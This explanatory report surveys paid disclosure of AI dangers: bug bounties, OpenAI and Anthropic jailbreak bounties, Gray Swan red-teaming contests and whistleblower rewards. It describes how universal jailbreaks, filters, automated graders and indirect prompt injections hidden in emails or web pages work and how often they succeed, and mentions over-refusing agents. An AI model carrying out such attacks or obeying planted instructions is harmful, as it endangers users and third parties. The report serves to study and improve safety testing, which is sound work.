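# Paying people to disclose dangerous AI capabilities: bounties, paid testing and whistleblower rewards

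## What dangerous knowledge about AI is paid for, and who holds it?

Paid disclosure of AI dangers means paying people who report that an AI system can help cause severe harm, or that the measures against such harm do not work. The money may come from the company that built the system, a government or a third party. The main forms are older than modern AI. Bug bounties and red teaming come from computer security, and whistleblower rewards from laws against fraud.

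A *dangerous capability* is something an AI system can do that could help cause severe harm, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon or breaking into the computers of a power grid. Companies use *safeguards* to stop users from getting harmful help. For example, they train the model to refuse or run a filter over its answers. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets the help anyway, such as one that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison when it would otherwise refuse. Many jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next, but a *universal jailbreak* works across many harmful questions.

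### Failed safeguards and unreported capabilities

If a tester gets a chatbot to answer a question about a pathogen that it should have refused, the tester has shown that a safeguard failed, but not that the answer would help anyone. The answer may be wrong or no better than a textbook, and it takes a biologist to tell. A company can also discover a previously unreported ability without any safeguard failing. For example, it may notice, before it has built any safeguards, that a half-trained model has become far better at attacking computers.

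A developer can often fix a failed safeguard alone, by retraining the model or tightening the filter and then retesting the input that got past it. A dangerous capability has no comparable fix. The developer can withhold the model, but other developers may well build a similar one later, so a report of a new capability is valuable mostly because it gives people more time to prepare.

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) designed a reporting system to gain that time. They use "dual-use" to mean roughly "dangerous". Their examples, taken from a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked, are making it much easier for non-experts to obtain weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A finder reports privately to a coordinator, ideally a government office, which sorts the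 reports and passes the serious ones to "defenders", the bodies that can act on them. For a biological danger, these might include a health department and the companies that make DNA to order.

The paper illustrates the scheme with an invented case. A developer discovers during training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. Government agencies then use the model to find and fix those flaws, so when a hostile state builds an equally capable model a year later, its attacks achieve little. This outcome depends on defenders acting on what they are told, and the paper concedes that for some risks, such as AI systems that operate autonomously, no US agency was clearly responsible for responding.

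Capabilities are also harder to define than failures. O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts, many of whom complained, unprompted, that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vagueness matters more once money is involved. Someone who offers to pay for jailbreaks can list in advance the questions that the model must not answer, but paying for capabilities requires deciding how much help is dangerous and then measuring it.

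### Outsiders and insiders

Outsiders, such as academics, security researchers and curious users, know what they can get a publicly available system to do. A great advantage of their findings is that anyone with access to the same model can repeat the test. But outsiders have to get past the safeguards to see what the model can do, so they mostly find failed safeguards. They cannot see which tests the company ran or what it concluded.

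An employee of an AI company may know how a model performed before the company added safeguards, what an unreleased model can do, or that managers released a product despite a warning. Outsiders can't reproduce that knowledge by questioning a chatbot. The evidence for it is documents and the employee's word. Even an anonymous report may reveal who wrote it if, for example, only a dozen people attended the meeting it describes.

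Some people fall in between. Companies contract outside evaluators, who may see a model before its release. One is METR, a research organisation that has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Evaluators often work under a *non-disclosure agreement* (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal what they learn. A biologist who tests an unreleased model under an NDA may therefore know of a danger but have no right to mention it.

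### Four forms of payment

A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders who privately report a flaw in a product. The company sets a budget and a scope, which says what outsiders may test and how. A *hunter*, someone who looks for flaws for the money, then sends in a description of the flaw, its severity and the steps to reproduce it. The company pays once its engineers confirm the flaw. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for reports of ordinary security flaws (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Such programmes usually rely on *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the maker first and publishes only after allowing time for a fix, commonly 90 days.

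A *safety bounty* applies the same idea to harmful behaviour by the model. Patrick Levermore, in a study for the think tank Rethink Priorities written in the first half of 2023, distinguishes such behaviour from security flaws, such as one that lets a hunter steal another user's account data. A hunter who gets the model to help with a virus could claim a safety bounty. A *jailbreak bounty* is a safety bounty for defeating safeguards.

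*Red teaming* means testing a system by attacking it. For example, a company might hire ten chemists for a month to try to get weapons advice out of a new model. A *whistleblower reward* is money for a person, usually an insider, whose report leads to a penalty. For example, an employee might tell a regulator that the company deceived investors and receive a share of the resulting fine. *Whistleblower protection* forbids the company to punish that employee but pays nothing for the report.

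The usual arrangements look like this, though individual programmes depart from them.

| Form | Who pays | Who receives the money | For what | When | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | The product's maker | Any outsider who keeps to the rules | A security flaw | After the maker confirms it | The maker; often the public, after a fix |
| Jailbreak bounty | Usually the AI developer | Outsiders, sometimes by invitation only | An input that defeats the safeguards | After the developer or a judge confirms it | The developer; others only if the rules allow |
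| Paid red teaming | The developer, or a government | Hired experts or a contracted firm | Time and skill, whatever they find | During the work, often before release | The client, who decides what to publish |
| Whistleblower reward | A government agency | Usually an employee or former employee | Information that leads to a penalty | After the penalty | The agency; the public if the case becomes public |

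Bounty hunters carry a risk that the table does not show. If they find nothing in a month, they earn nothing, whereas a hired tester still earns a fee. Ellis and Stevens interviewed hackers about bounty hunting for *Bounty Everything*, which describes it as insecure gig work.

Paying for findings can also keep them from the public. Levermore warns that if developers insist on keeping submissions private, a bounty will attract people who would have explored the model anyway and give them a reason not to publish striking examples of danger. The developer may then be the only party besides the bounty hunter that knows, whereas a regulator who pays a whistleblower learns something the company preferred to keep to itself.

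### Why people stay silent without payment

Charlie Miller, a security researcher, prepared two attacks on Apple's Safari browser for Pwn2Own, a hacking contest with cash prizes. A week before the event, the organisers announced that nobody could win twice, so Miller used only one. In *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*, an oral history of bug bounties (Fisher, 2021), Miller says that reporting the other to Apple would have made everyone safer, but "there wasn't much to get out of that". Miller left it unreported for a year, during which anyone else who found the flaw could have used it, and then won the contest again with the same attack.

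Miller ran no great risk by reporting and still saw no reason to bother, since reporting takes the finder's time and nearly all the benefit goes to strangers. People who test AI models have had more to lose. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaking, and that the companies did not clearly state when research was exempt. The paper reports suspended accounts at four companies and points to two US laws, on computer fraud and on copyright, under which a company might sue. The uncertainty also gave researchers a reason to study milder problems. This evidence comes largely from conversations among the authors and their colleagues. It leaves out everyone the rules had already frightened off, so it may well understate the effect.

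The paper proposed a *safe harbour*, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith and follow set rules. A student who jailbreaks a chatbot, reports it promptly and keeps the details private would keep their account and be protected from a lawsuit. The safe harbours that existed in early 2024 mostly covered conventional security research. OpenAI widened its own to include research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper.

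Employees who disclose a dangerous capability risk losing their jobs. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in June 2024 that US law gave no whistleblower protection to AI companies' staff or contracted evaluators who wanted to report a capability, and that many of these people had signed NDAs. They also described cases where checking for a capability is itself a crime. For example, a person who wants to confirm that a model can design an illegal drug might have to make the drug.

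Even people willing to report an AI flaw may not know where to send the report. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many researchers had not heard of the channels that OpenAI and Anthropic run. Only three of the systems accept anonymous reports. Someone who finds a flaw that affects several companies' models has to file a separate report with each company, on forms that range from seven fields to 53.

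Money can compensate bounty hunters for their time and perhaps for filling in tedious forms, but it does not restore a suspended account or release anyone from an NDA. It may also cause *crowding out*, the weakening of a moral motive when someone offers money for the same act. For example, an engineer who would have reported a fault out of duty starts to see reporting as paid work, and skips it when the fee looks small. A bounty for a working universal jailbreak also encourages people to produce an *information hazard*, which is true information whose spread could cause harm.

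### From browser bugs to safety bounties

In 1983 the software firm Hunter & Ready offered a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its new operating system. Fisher reports that few others copied the idea until Netscape offered cash and merchandise for security bugs in a test version of its web browser. Netscape made the offer on 10 October 1995, according to a timeline at the University of Fribourg. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, followed in 2004 with $500 for a critical flaw. Its staff argued over why someone who found a bug should be paid when a volunteer who wrote a feature was not. One answer was that bugs could already be sold on the black market. By the end of the decade, Miller was arguing for "No More Free Bugs" at a security conference.

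Large companies adopted bug bounties, and platforms such as HackerOne emerged to run the programmes for them. Google paid out $3 million in 2016. In 2026 it suspended the bounty for its open-source software after receiving a large number of AI-generated reports, most of them invalid (Garland, 2026, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*). The company has promised an update on a redesigned programme in early 2027.

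The first proposals to extend bounties from software flaws to AI behaviour concerned discrimination. In *Bias Bounty Programs as a Method of Combatting Bias in AI*, Rubinovitz (2018) proposed that companies pay people who find bias in their systems, since those people could otherwise only turn to the press. Rubinovitz expected false reports to be the most likely nuisance. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage and colleagues (2020) widened the proposal to "bias and safety bounties" and urged developers to try them, arguing that outsiders had too little incentive to look for such problems and no formal way to report them. Their examples of safety issues included whether a system stays reliable in conditions unlike its training, but not whether it could help with weapons.

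They thought the analogy with software was imperfect. A developer would have to set prices for different degrees of severity, decide who evaluates submissions and when to disclose them, and avoid perverse incentives, and there might be too few hunters to give much assurance. They also suggested that a bounty could sometimes reward reports of problems with no ready fix, because users benefit from knowing a system's limits. That is the argument for paying people to find dangerous capabilities as well as jailbreaks. Levermore's preferred design in 2023 also covered capabilities. An independent body would define thresholds for dangerous capabilities and pay hunters up to $1 million a prize for showing that a model had crossed one.

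In 2022 OpenAI ran the ChatGPT Feedback Contest, which gave small prizes for reports of problematic answers. In early 2024 the big developers' bug bounties still centred on conventional security, and their rules treated jailbreaking as misuse. Several of these developers have since begun to pay for jailbreaks, as have outside firms. The security company Gray Swan relaunched its jailbreaking contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

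## How do AI companies' jailbreak bounties work, and what have they found?

Among the large developers, OpenAI and Anthropic have done the most to pay outsiders for jailbreaks. Both mainly want universal jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological weapons, and both usually choose who may take part. They have published few results, the most detailed of which come from a week in February 2025 when Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of its chatbot, Claude. Four entrants got it to answer every question in the challenge, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total.

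### One submission to OpenAI

In July, OpenAI (2026) announced the Bio Bounty Program, a standing private programme. Applicants need a ChatGPT account and fill in a short form with their name, affiliation and relevant experience. OpenAI reviews applications as they arrive. Accepted applicants sign an NDA and join a private platform.

The task is to get the model to answer a fixed set of biology questions that it should refuse. In the spring 2026 round, which covered GPT-5.5, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set five questions and required one prompt that worked on all of them. The prompt had to work in a new conversation, without triggering the automated checks that flag or block dangerous conversations.

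These conditions select for the jailbreaks that would help a malicious user most. Someone else could copy a single prompt that works on every question and use it immediately. Finding a separate jailbreak for each question takes more skill, and a jailbreak that triggers an alert gives the company a chance to intervene.

OpenAI then judges the answers. Its public terms contain no grading standard, so the virologist cannot know in advance how complete an answer must be. In the GPT-5.5 round, only the first person to clear all five questions could win the full prize, though OpenAI could choose to pay smaller sums for partial success. The NDA covers prompts, the model's answers, findings and all communications, so a hunter who thinks OpenAI judged wrongly cannot show anyone the evidence.

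### How OpenAI's terms changed

OpenAI has announced four versions of the bounty.

| Announced or opened | Model | Questions | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten, on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten, on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, only in the desktop version of the coding tool Codex | Five, on biology | $25,000 |
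| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | Number not announced | $50,000 |

The first round, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), covered a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. Applicants had to send a 150-word plan and their track record. It also offered $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten questions using several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the same sums but made the task harder by adding the rule about moderation. By April 2026, OpenAI had dropped the $10,000 prize from the terms.

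In July 2026 OpenAI doubled the main prize, without giving a reason, and made the bounty permanent. The higher sum also applied to GPT-5.5, which had 18 days of testing left.

In its July announcement, OpenAI described the programme as covering frontier models "starting with GPT‑5.6 and going forward", which suggests that hunters may also test newer models. But OpenAI tells only participants when the scope changes, so outsiders cannot check whether it includes GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026 according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

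None of the four announcements mentions whether anyone won an earlier round. If nobody did, the safeguards may have held up well, or the prize may have attracted too few capable people.

### Anthropic's first bounty and its public test

Anthropic started earlier and has published more. By August 2024, it was already running an invitation-only bounty for its released models. That month, in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, it offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a safeguard it had not yet released.

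The safeguard was a pair of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. One checks the user's input and the other checks the model's output, and either can block the exchange. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples that it generated from a written list of allowed content, such as recipes for mustard, and forbidden content, such as recipes for mustard gas.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bounty program that gave participants two months to get a model protected by a prototype filter to answer ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, about 16 hours each, and nobody found one jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten. However, the prototype also refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. Blocking more makes a filter harder to beat, so this result could not show that a practical version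 would resist jailbreaks.

Anthropic then opened a test to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It offered no money at first, but on the third day it announced rewards of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and roughly 3,700 hours of work. Its chart shows all 339 passing the first question, so the count may exclude people who failed it. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and that another was borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and had to be given parts of one answer. The other two got detailed answers to every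 question but did not meet the contest's definition of "universal". Anthropic still paid all four, a total of $55,000. That is about $15 per hour of participants' work, but more than 300 participants earned nothing.

The test was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and update the filters in response.

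The grader, a copy of Claude, compared each answer with one from an internal model without safeguards and passed the answer if enough details matched. This measured how much the filters let through without checking whether the details were correct, so a winning entry proved that a safeguard had failed but did not prove a dangerous capability. The grader also sometimes refused to grade, including about 10% of submissions on the fourth question. Anthropic later calculated that fixing such problems would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions.

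### Anthropic's later programmes

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) raised the maximum reward to $25,000. Invited hunters attacked an updated version of the filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet until 18 May. On 22 May, Anthropic moved them to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4, which it released with the stronger safeguards. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had spotted on social media or forums, even if they had no part in making them.

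The maximum has since risen to $35,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which has no end date, gives hunters free access to a copy of the latest model and its filters. They try to extract answers to a set of biology questions, and Anthropic pays on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Paying for accuracy brings the bounty closer to measuring real danger, although Anthropic alone applies the scale and keeps it private. Participants may say that they take part but may not reveal a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

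Anthropic's August 2024 bounty covered both weapons and cyberattacks. In summer 2026, the company started a separate programme for cyberattacks, inviting security researchers to report jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5 through HackerOne. It did not announce any payment amounts. Before the programme began, in June, Anthropic publicly rejected a researcher's claim that Fable 5's safeguards had been broken. The journalist Kovacs reported the company's explanation that some of the outputs came from elsewhere and the rest contained only general information from public sources. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's view that the industry had no consistent way to assess jailbreaks.

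Anthropic therefore drafted a severity scale, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It adds up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find it

If a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, it is rated 0, regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been rated highly, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would be rated 0 today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

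Anthropic designed the scale to help companies and governments discuss risk. Using it to set bounties would pay careless hunters more than discreet ones, because a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores lower than one already circulating.

Bounty hunters also depend on the company to reply. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, relays a single researcher's complaint that Anthropic does not answer emails about its mistakes. The researcher had described several ways past its chatbots' protections in July, and says that a jailbreak still works.

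### What other companies leave out

When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, compared seven developers in July 2025, it found only Anthropic paying for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI opened its biology bounty that month. Google excluded jailbreaks from its programme for reporting abuse of AI products, and Meta restricted its bounties to privacy and security. The institute found no such bounty at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI.

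Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, surveyed the wider industry. They took 264 companies from the market researcher Gartner's lists of AI products and collected their public rules for reporting flaws. They found no way to report a flaw at 96 of the companies. About 40% ran a paid bounty. Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws at all, and their rules treated different flaws very differently:

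| Type of AI flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planting text that hijacks someone else's AI) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up facts) | 1 | 6 |

Companies tend to pay for reports of flaws that could harm the company or another customer. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because, it said, they affect only the "user's own session". That reasoning makes sense if the worst result is a rude reply, but not if a jailbreak could help someone make a biological weapon, because the people at risk are not using the chatbot.

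Companies gave several other reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight wanted clearer evidence of harm, and seven said the supposed flaw was expected behavior. Five, including Meta, objected that results could not be reproduced reliably. Only two, including OpenAI, argued that the flaw could not be patched.

Microsoft had revised its AI rules more often than any other company in the survey, mostly changing its reward amounts and grading criteria. It publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws. One of these flaws is an input that makes a model behave very unexpectedly. Microsoft's definition requires the result to be "deterministic", so a trick that works only occasionally would not qualify.

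The survey covers public rules up to August 2025. Ten companies ran private bounties whose scope Piao and colleagues could not see, so some may have paid invited participants for jailbreaks. Google still excluded jailbreaks in spring 2026, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. It offered up to $20,000 for the most serious AI flaws in its most important products, such as an attack that makes its AI take harmful actions, but nothing for getting a model to produce forbidden content.

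### Jailbreaks and ordinary flaws: the prices

Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programs that published their prices for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for ordinary flaws, nine usually paid more and four paid less. No program's top reward for an AI flaw was higher than its top reward for an ordinary one.

OpenAI's prices fit that pattern. Pogorelec reports that since November 2026, OpenAI has offered a base payment of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one. Bonuses can raise the total to $172,000. The $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak is more than the base payment for most critical security flaws, but less than a third of the maximum.

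OpenAI pays far less for other safety problems. In March 2026, it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026). The program mainly covers AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, for example by browsing the web or sending email. SecurityWeek reported that the program's top reward was $7,500.

Typical payments are much smaller than these maximums. By mid-June 2023, OpenAI's security bounty, which then offered up to $20,000, had accepted 50 reports and paid an average of about $786 for each, according to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. The forum essay, written between late April and early June 2026, counts six rewarded reports for the newer safety programme, which it says began in July 2025, eight months before the public launch. The average payment over the previous three months was $250, the programme's minimum.

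### Is the scope too narrow?

The essay argues that these bounties exclude many important findings. OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks. Its biology bounty accepts them, but only from approved applicants with relevant experience, and at the time only for one model in one product. Someone without credentials who happened to find a way to get serious help with a weapon from a model might not be paid by any programme. The essay proposes that every developer reward evidence that its models give substantial help with such weapons or with cyberattacks, and that newcomers be able to prove their ability in a test environment.

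The essay offers three possible explanations for the six rewards: OpenAI's systems may be robust, too few people may know about the bounty, or the company may be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. The essay considers the first most likely but notes that outsiders cannot check, because OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepted or rejected and why. It suggests publishing examples of both, which would also keep bounty hunters from working on reports that have no chance of being accepted.

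A wider scope would bring in more reports, since many people can get a chatbot to say something it should not, and someone has to read every report. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information easily found with a search engine. Anthropic says it kept its May 2025 bounty invitation-only so that it could give timely feedback. The essay proposes using AI to grade submissions, but given the errors in Anthropic's automated grader, people would probably still have to check the disputed ones.

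### Is the reproducibility rule too strict?

The essay also objects to OpenAI's rule that an attack must work at least half the time. OpenAI applies this rule to one kind of flaw, in which an attacker's text hijacks someone else's AI agent. Such an attack can have many victims even with a low success rate. If instructions hidden on a web page take over 10% of the agents that read it, the attack fails the 50% test, but about 100 of every 1,000 agents that read the page will obey the attacker.

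A rule like this makes sense because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and then fail fifty times. Engineers who can't reproduce a failure will struggle to tell whether they have fixed it. The essay itself quotes an exception to the rule, under which OpenAI accepts attacks that work only some of the time if the impact is high and the hunter can show that the result was not a fluke.

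A better test would combine the success rate with the number of attempts an attacker gets and the harm each success causes. A hunter could then show, for example, that an attack worked in 20 of 200 attempts. That rate is far below half, but it is strong evidence that the attack didn't work by accident.

### Can developers fix jailbreaks?

In 2023, when it opened its security bounty, OpenAI gave its main reason for leaving jailbreaks out of ordinary bounties. According to The Record, the company argued that problems with what the model says are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Under the bounty's rules, OpenAI paid nothing for reports of such problems and directed them to a separate form, but it offered safe harbour to people researching them.

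An ordinary software flaw usually sits in particular lines of code, and correcting them stops the attack. A model's refusals, however, come from training that affects the whole model. Training it to refuse one harmful prompt may leave a slightly reworded version working, or make the model refuse harmless questions too. A company that paid a bounty for every variation might pay many times for the same weakness.

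But developers do fix particular jailbreaks. After a report about Fable 5, Anthropic added a filter that blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the reported method, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards*. OpenAI retested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to make sure they no longer worked. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tests models before release, found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused one set of dangerous requests when its separate filters were off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them.

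These fixes are still weaker than a good software patch. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To prevent that, the company would have to notice the repeated attempts and block the account.

Because jailbreaks are hard to fix, it therefore makes sense to pay only for serious ones, and to pay once for variations of the same method. But the difficulty is a poor reason to exclude all jailbreaks, and OpenAI's own biology bounty pays for the kind of problem that its general programme turns away. Brundage and colleagues argue for rewarding the discovery of problems that have no ready fix, but their argument depends on users learning about those problems, and users don't learn about them under the current NDAs.

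## What do open contests and hired testers add?

Company-run bounties test one developer's safeguards against a limited group of hunters. Open contests bring in more people and let them attack many companies' models under the same rules. Hired testers can start before a model is released, and some measure what the model can do as well as what it refuses. What all these people find depends partly on what they are paid for.

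| Payment | What testers look for | What they neglect | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize for the best result | One striking result | Common, dull failures | The judge may work for the company that the entries embarrass |
| Fee per finding | Many results that are easy to confirm | Severe failures that take long to find | The payer saves money by rejecting reports, and the tester gains by splitting one flaw into several |
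| Salary or contract | Whatever the client asks about | Anything the client leaves out | The tester wants the client's next contract |

Suppose a chatbot has 50 minor flaws and one severe flaw that takes a month to find. At $100 per flaw, a tester would earn $5,000 for finding all the minor flaws and $100 for finding the severe one. A prize for the best result makes the severe flaw worth pursuing, but only for someone who can afford to work for a month and might earn nothing. A salaried tester can spend the month looking for it, provided the employer wants it found.

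### The ChatGPT Feedback Contest

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022) opened on 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, and took entries until the end of the year. Users sent in problematic answers from ChatGPT, and a panel of OpenAI staff chose the winners, giving equal weight to what an entry showed about risks in ordinary use, how novel it was, and whether it suggested ways to collect feedback from a wider range of people. According to Levermore's study for Rethink Priorities, the contest drew 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes, each worth $500 in credits for using OpenAI's models.

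Levermore reports that one researcher felt none of the entries taught OpenAI's researchers anything valuable. The contest produced more examples of known problems but no new kind of problem. The researcher mainly blamed the contest's set-up, and would in future require each entrant to submit a set of examples pointing to one specific issue. Twenty similar odd answers suggest a pattern that engineers can investigate, while a single one may be a fluke.

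This is one person's verdict on a contest that OpenAI put together quickly. Its staff spent about two working days on the criteria and a few more on judging. Outsiders could not check the verdict when the study appeared, because OpenAI had not published the entries. Levermore also sees some use in repeated reports of known problems, because their frequency shows which weaknesses are easiest to find by chance.

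### Gray Swan's public contests

Gray Swan runs contests on a website called the Arena, where people try to make AI models break their rules. Three of them have published figures:

| Contest | Prize money | Entrants | Models | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2024 | $40,000 | 631 | 25 | 100,000 | 10,000 jailbreaks submitted |
| March–April 2025 | $171,800 | Almost 2,000 | 22 | 1.8 million | Over 62,000 |
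| Late 2025 | $40,000 | 464 | 13 | About 272,000 | 8,648 |

The 2024 figures come from Gray Swan (2024). Most of the models in that contest were chatbots. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that entrants often jailbroke models from Chinese developers within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever entrants could usually jailbreak them within about a day. The best performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, who would have had little relevant experience to list on OpenAI's application form.

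The 2025 contest moved on to AI agents. Entrants faced 44 simulated jobs, such as a medical clerk with access to patients' records, and tried to make the agent break a rule, for example by revealing another patient's file. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the results, reports that every model failed repeatedly on every type of task. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. When success is measured by user session instead, attacks typed directly to the agent worked 5.7% of the time, and attacks hidden in material the agent read worked 27.1%.

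The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sponsored the contest together with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, the page of rules, divides the money as follows:

- $86,000 for the entrants with the most successes
- $45,000 shared equally among successes
- $25,800 in bonuses of $300 for being first to make a model fail every task in a given round
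- $10,000 for people who found harmless requests that the agents refused
- $5,000 for beginners, at $100 each

The equal share worked like a fee per finding, except that Gray Swan fixed the total in advance. In its example, a $15,000 pool divided among 3,000 successes pays $5 for each. A fixed pool removes one conflict of interest, since the organiser saves nothing by rejecting a valid report. It also makes entrants compete, because each new success lowers the payment for the others. The rules barred entrants from sharing their methods until 30 days after the contest ended.

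Across the whole contest, prize money came to less than $3 per success. OpenAI and Anthropic offer $25,000 or more for a universal jailbreak, but most of the contest's successes, such as getting a simulated clerk to reveal an invented patient's file, were much less serious than getting help to build a weapon.

The $10,000 for wrongly refused requests helped to expose models that resisted attacks only by refusing too much.

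### Does paying by the number of successes work?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed the contest of late 2025. Entrants tried to hijack an agent by planting text in emails, web pages or code, and an attack counted only if the agent gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A persistent attacker could still succeed despite a low rate per attempt. At least one attempt worked against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini in all 37.

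The success rates overstate how often a single attack would work in real life, because entrants could read the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. They also chose their own targets, and a few skilled entrants produced a large share of the successes.

Some successful attacks work more widely than others, which a count of successes doesn't show. After the contest, the researchers tried a selection of successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen model never worked on Opus. A flat fee pays the same for both, even though the first kind exposes a weakness that many companies share. An organiser could hold back part of the money until after such a retest and then pay more for attacks that work widely.

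Counting successes also rewards repetition. Dziemian and colleagues found that one person had submitted 63 nearly identical attacks, which between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 were included in the total of 8,648 successes, although a developer would learn about as much from one of them as from the whole set. The 2025 rules limited this by counting each entrant's success only once per task and model, but an entrant could still earn another reward by using the same trick on a different task.

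An experiment with automated attack tools suggests that repetition among the attacks found can mislead developers. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes how researchers at three universities ran two such tools against a small model, then retrained a separate copy of the model on each tool's findings. One tool produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers tested both copies with new attacks on 40 tasks chosen because they were easy to break. At worst, the attacks succeeded on 19 of the 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection and on 11 against the other. The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups.

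The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the larger collection contained more copies but didn't cover many more weaknesses. The test was small and its attackers were programs, but a person who earns $5 per success has the same reason to reuse what works. To discourage repetition, the researchers gave the tool an extra reward for each new technique. Gray Swan tried something similar with people at a hacker convention, where its *DEF CON 33* contest offered four prizes of $250 for the attacks its judges found most interesting.

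### Who pays for the contests and who gets the data?

After the late 2025 contest, each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on models that anyone can download. The British institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, received everything. The public got 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed against every closed model. This arrangement is more open than the developers' own bounties, and it lets the two governments compare companies that would not show each other their failures.

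According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the government took part because contestants keep inventing new attacks. A fixed set of test questions soon becomes too easy, since real attackers adapt to each defence. CAISI plans to use the competition data to improve its own tests.

The organiser, Gray Swan, has a conflict of interest because it depends on AI companies as customers and might prefer not to embarrass them. Its *Latest News* page announces $40 million of new investment and names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform. Staff of all three companies also co-wrote the paper on the late 2025 contest.

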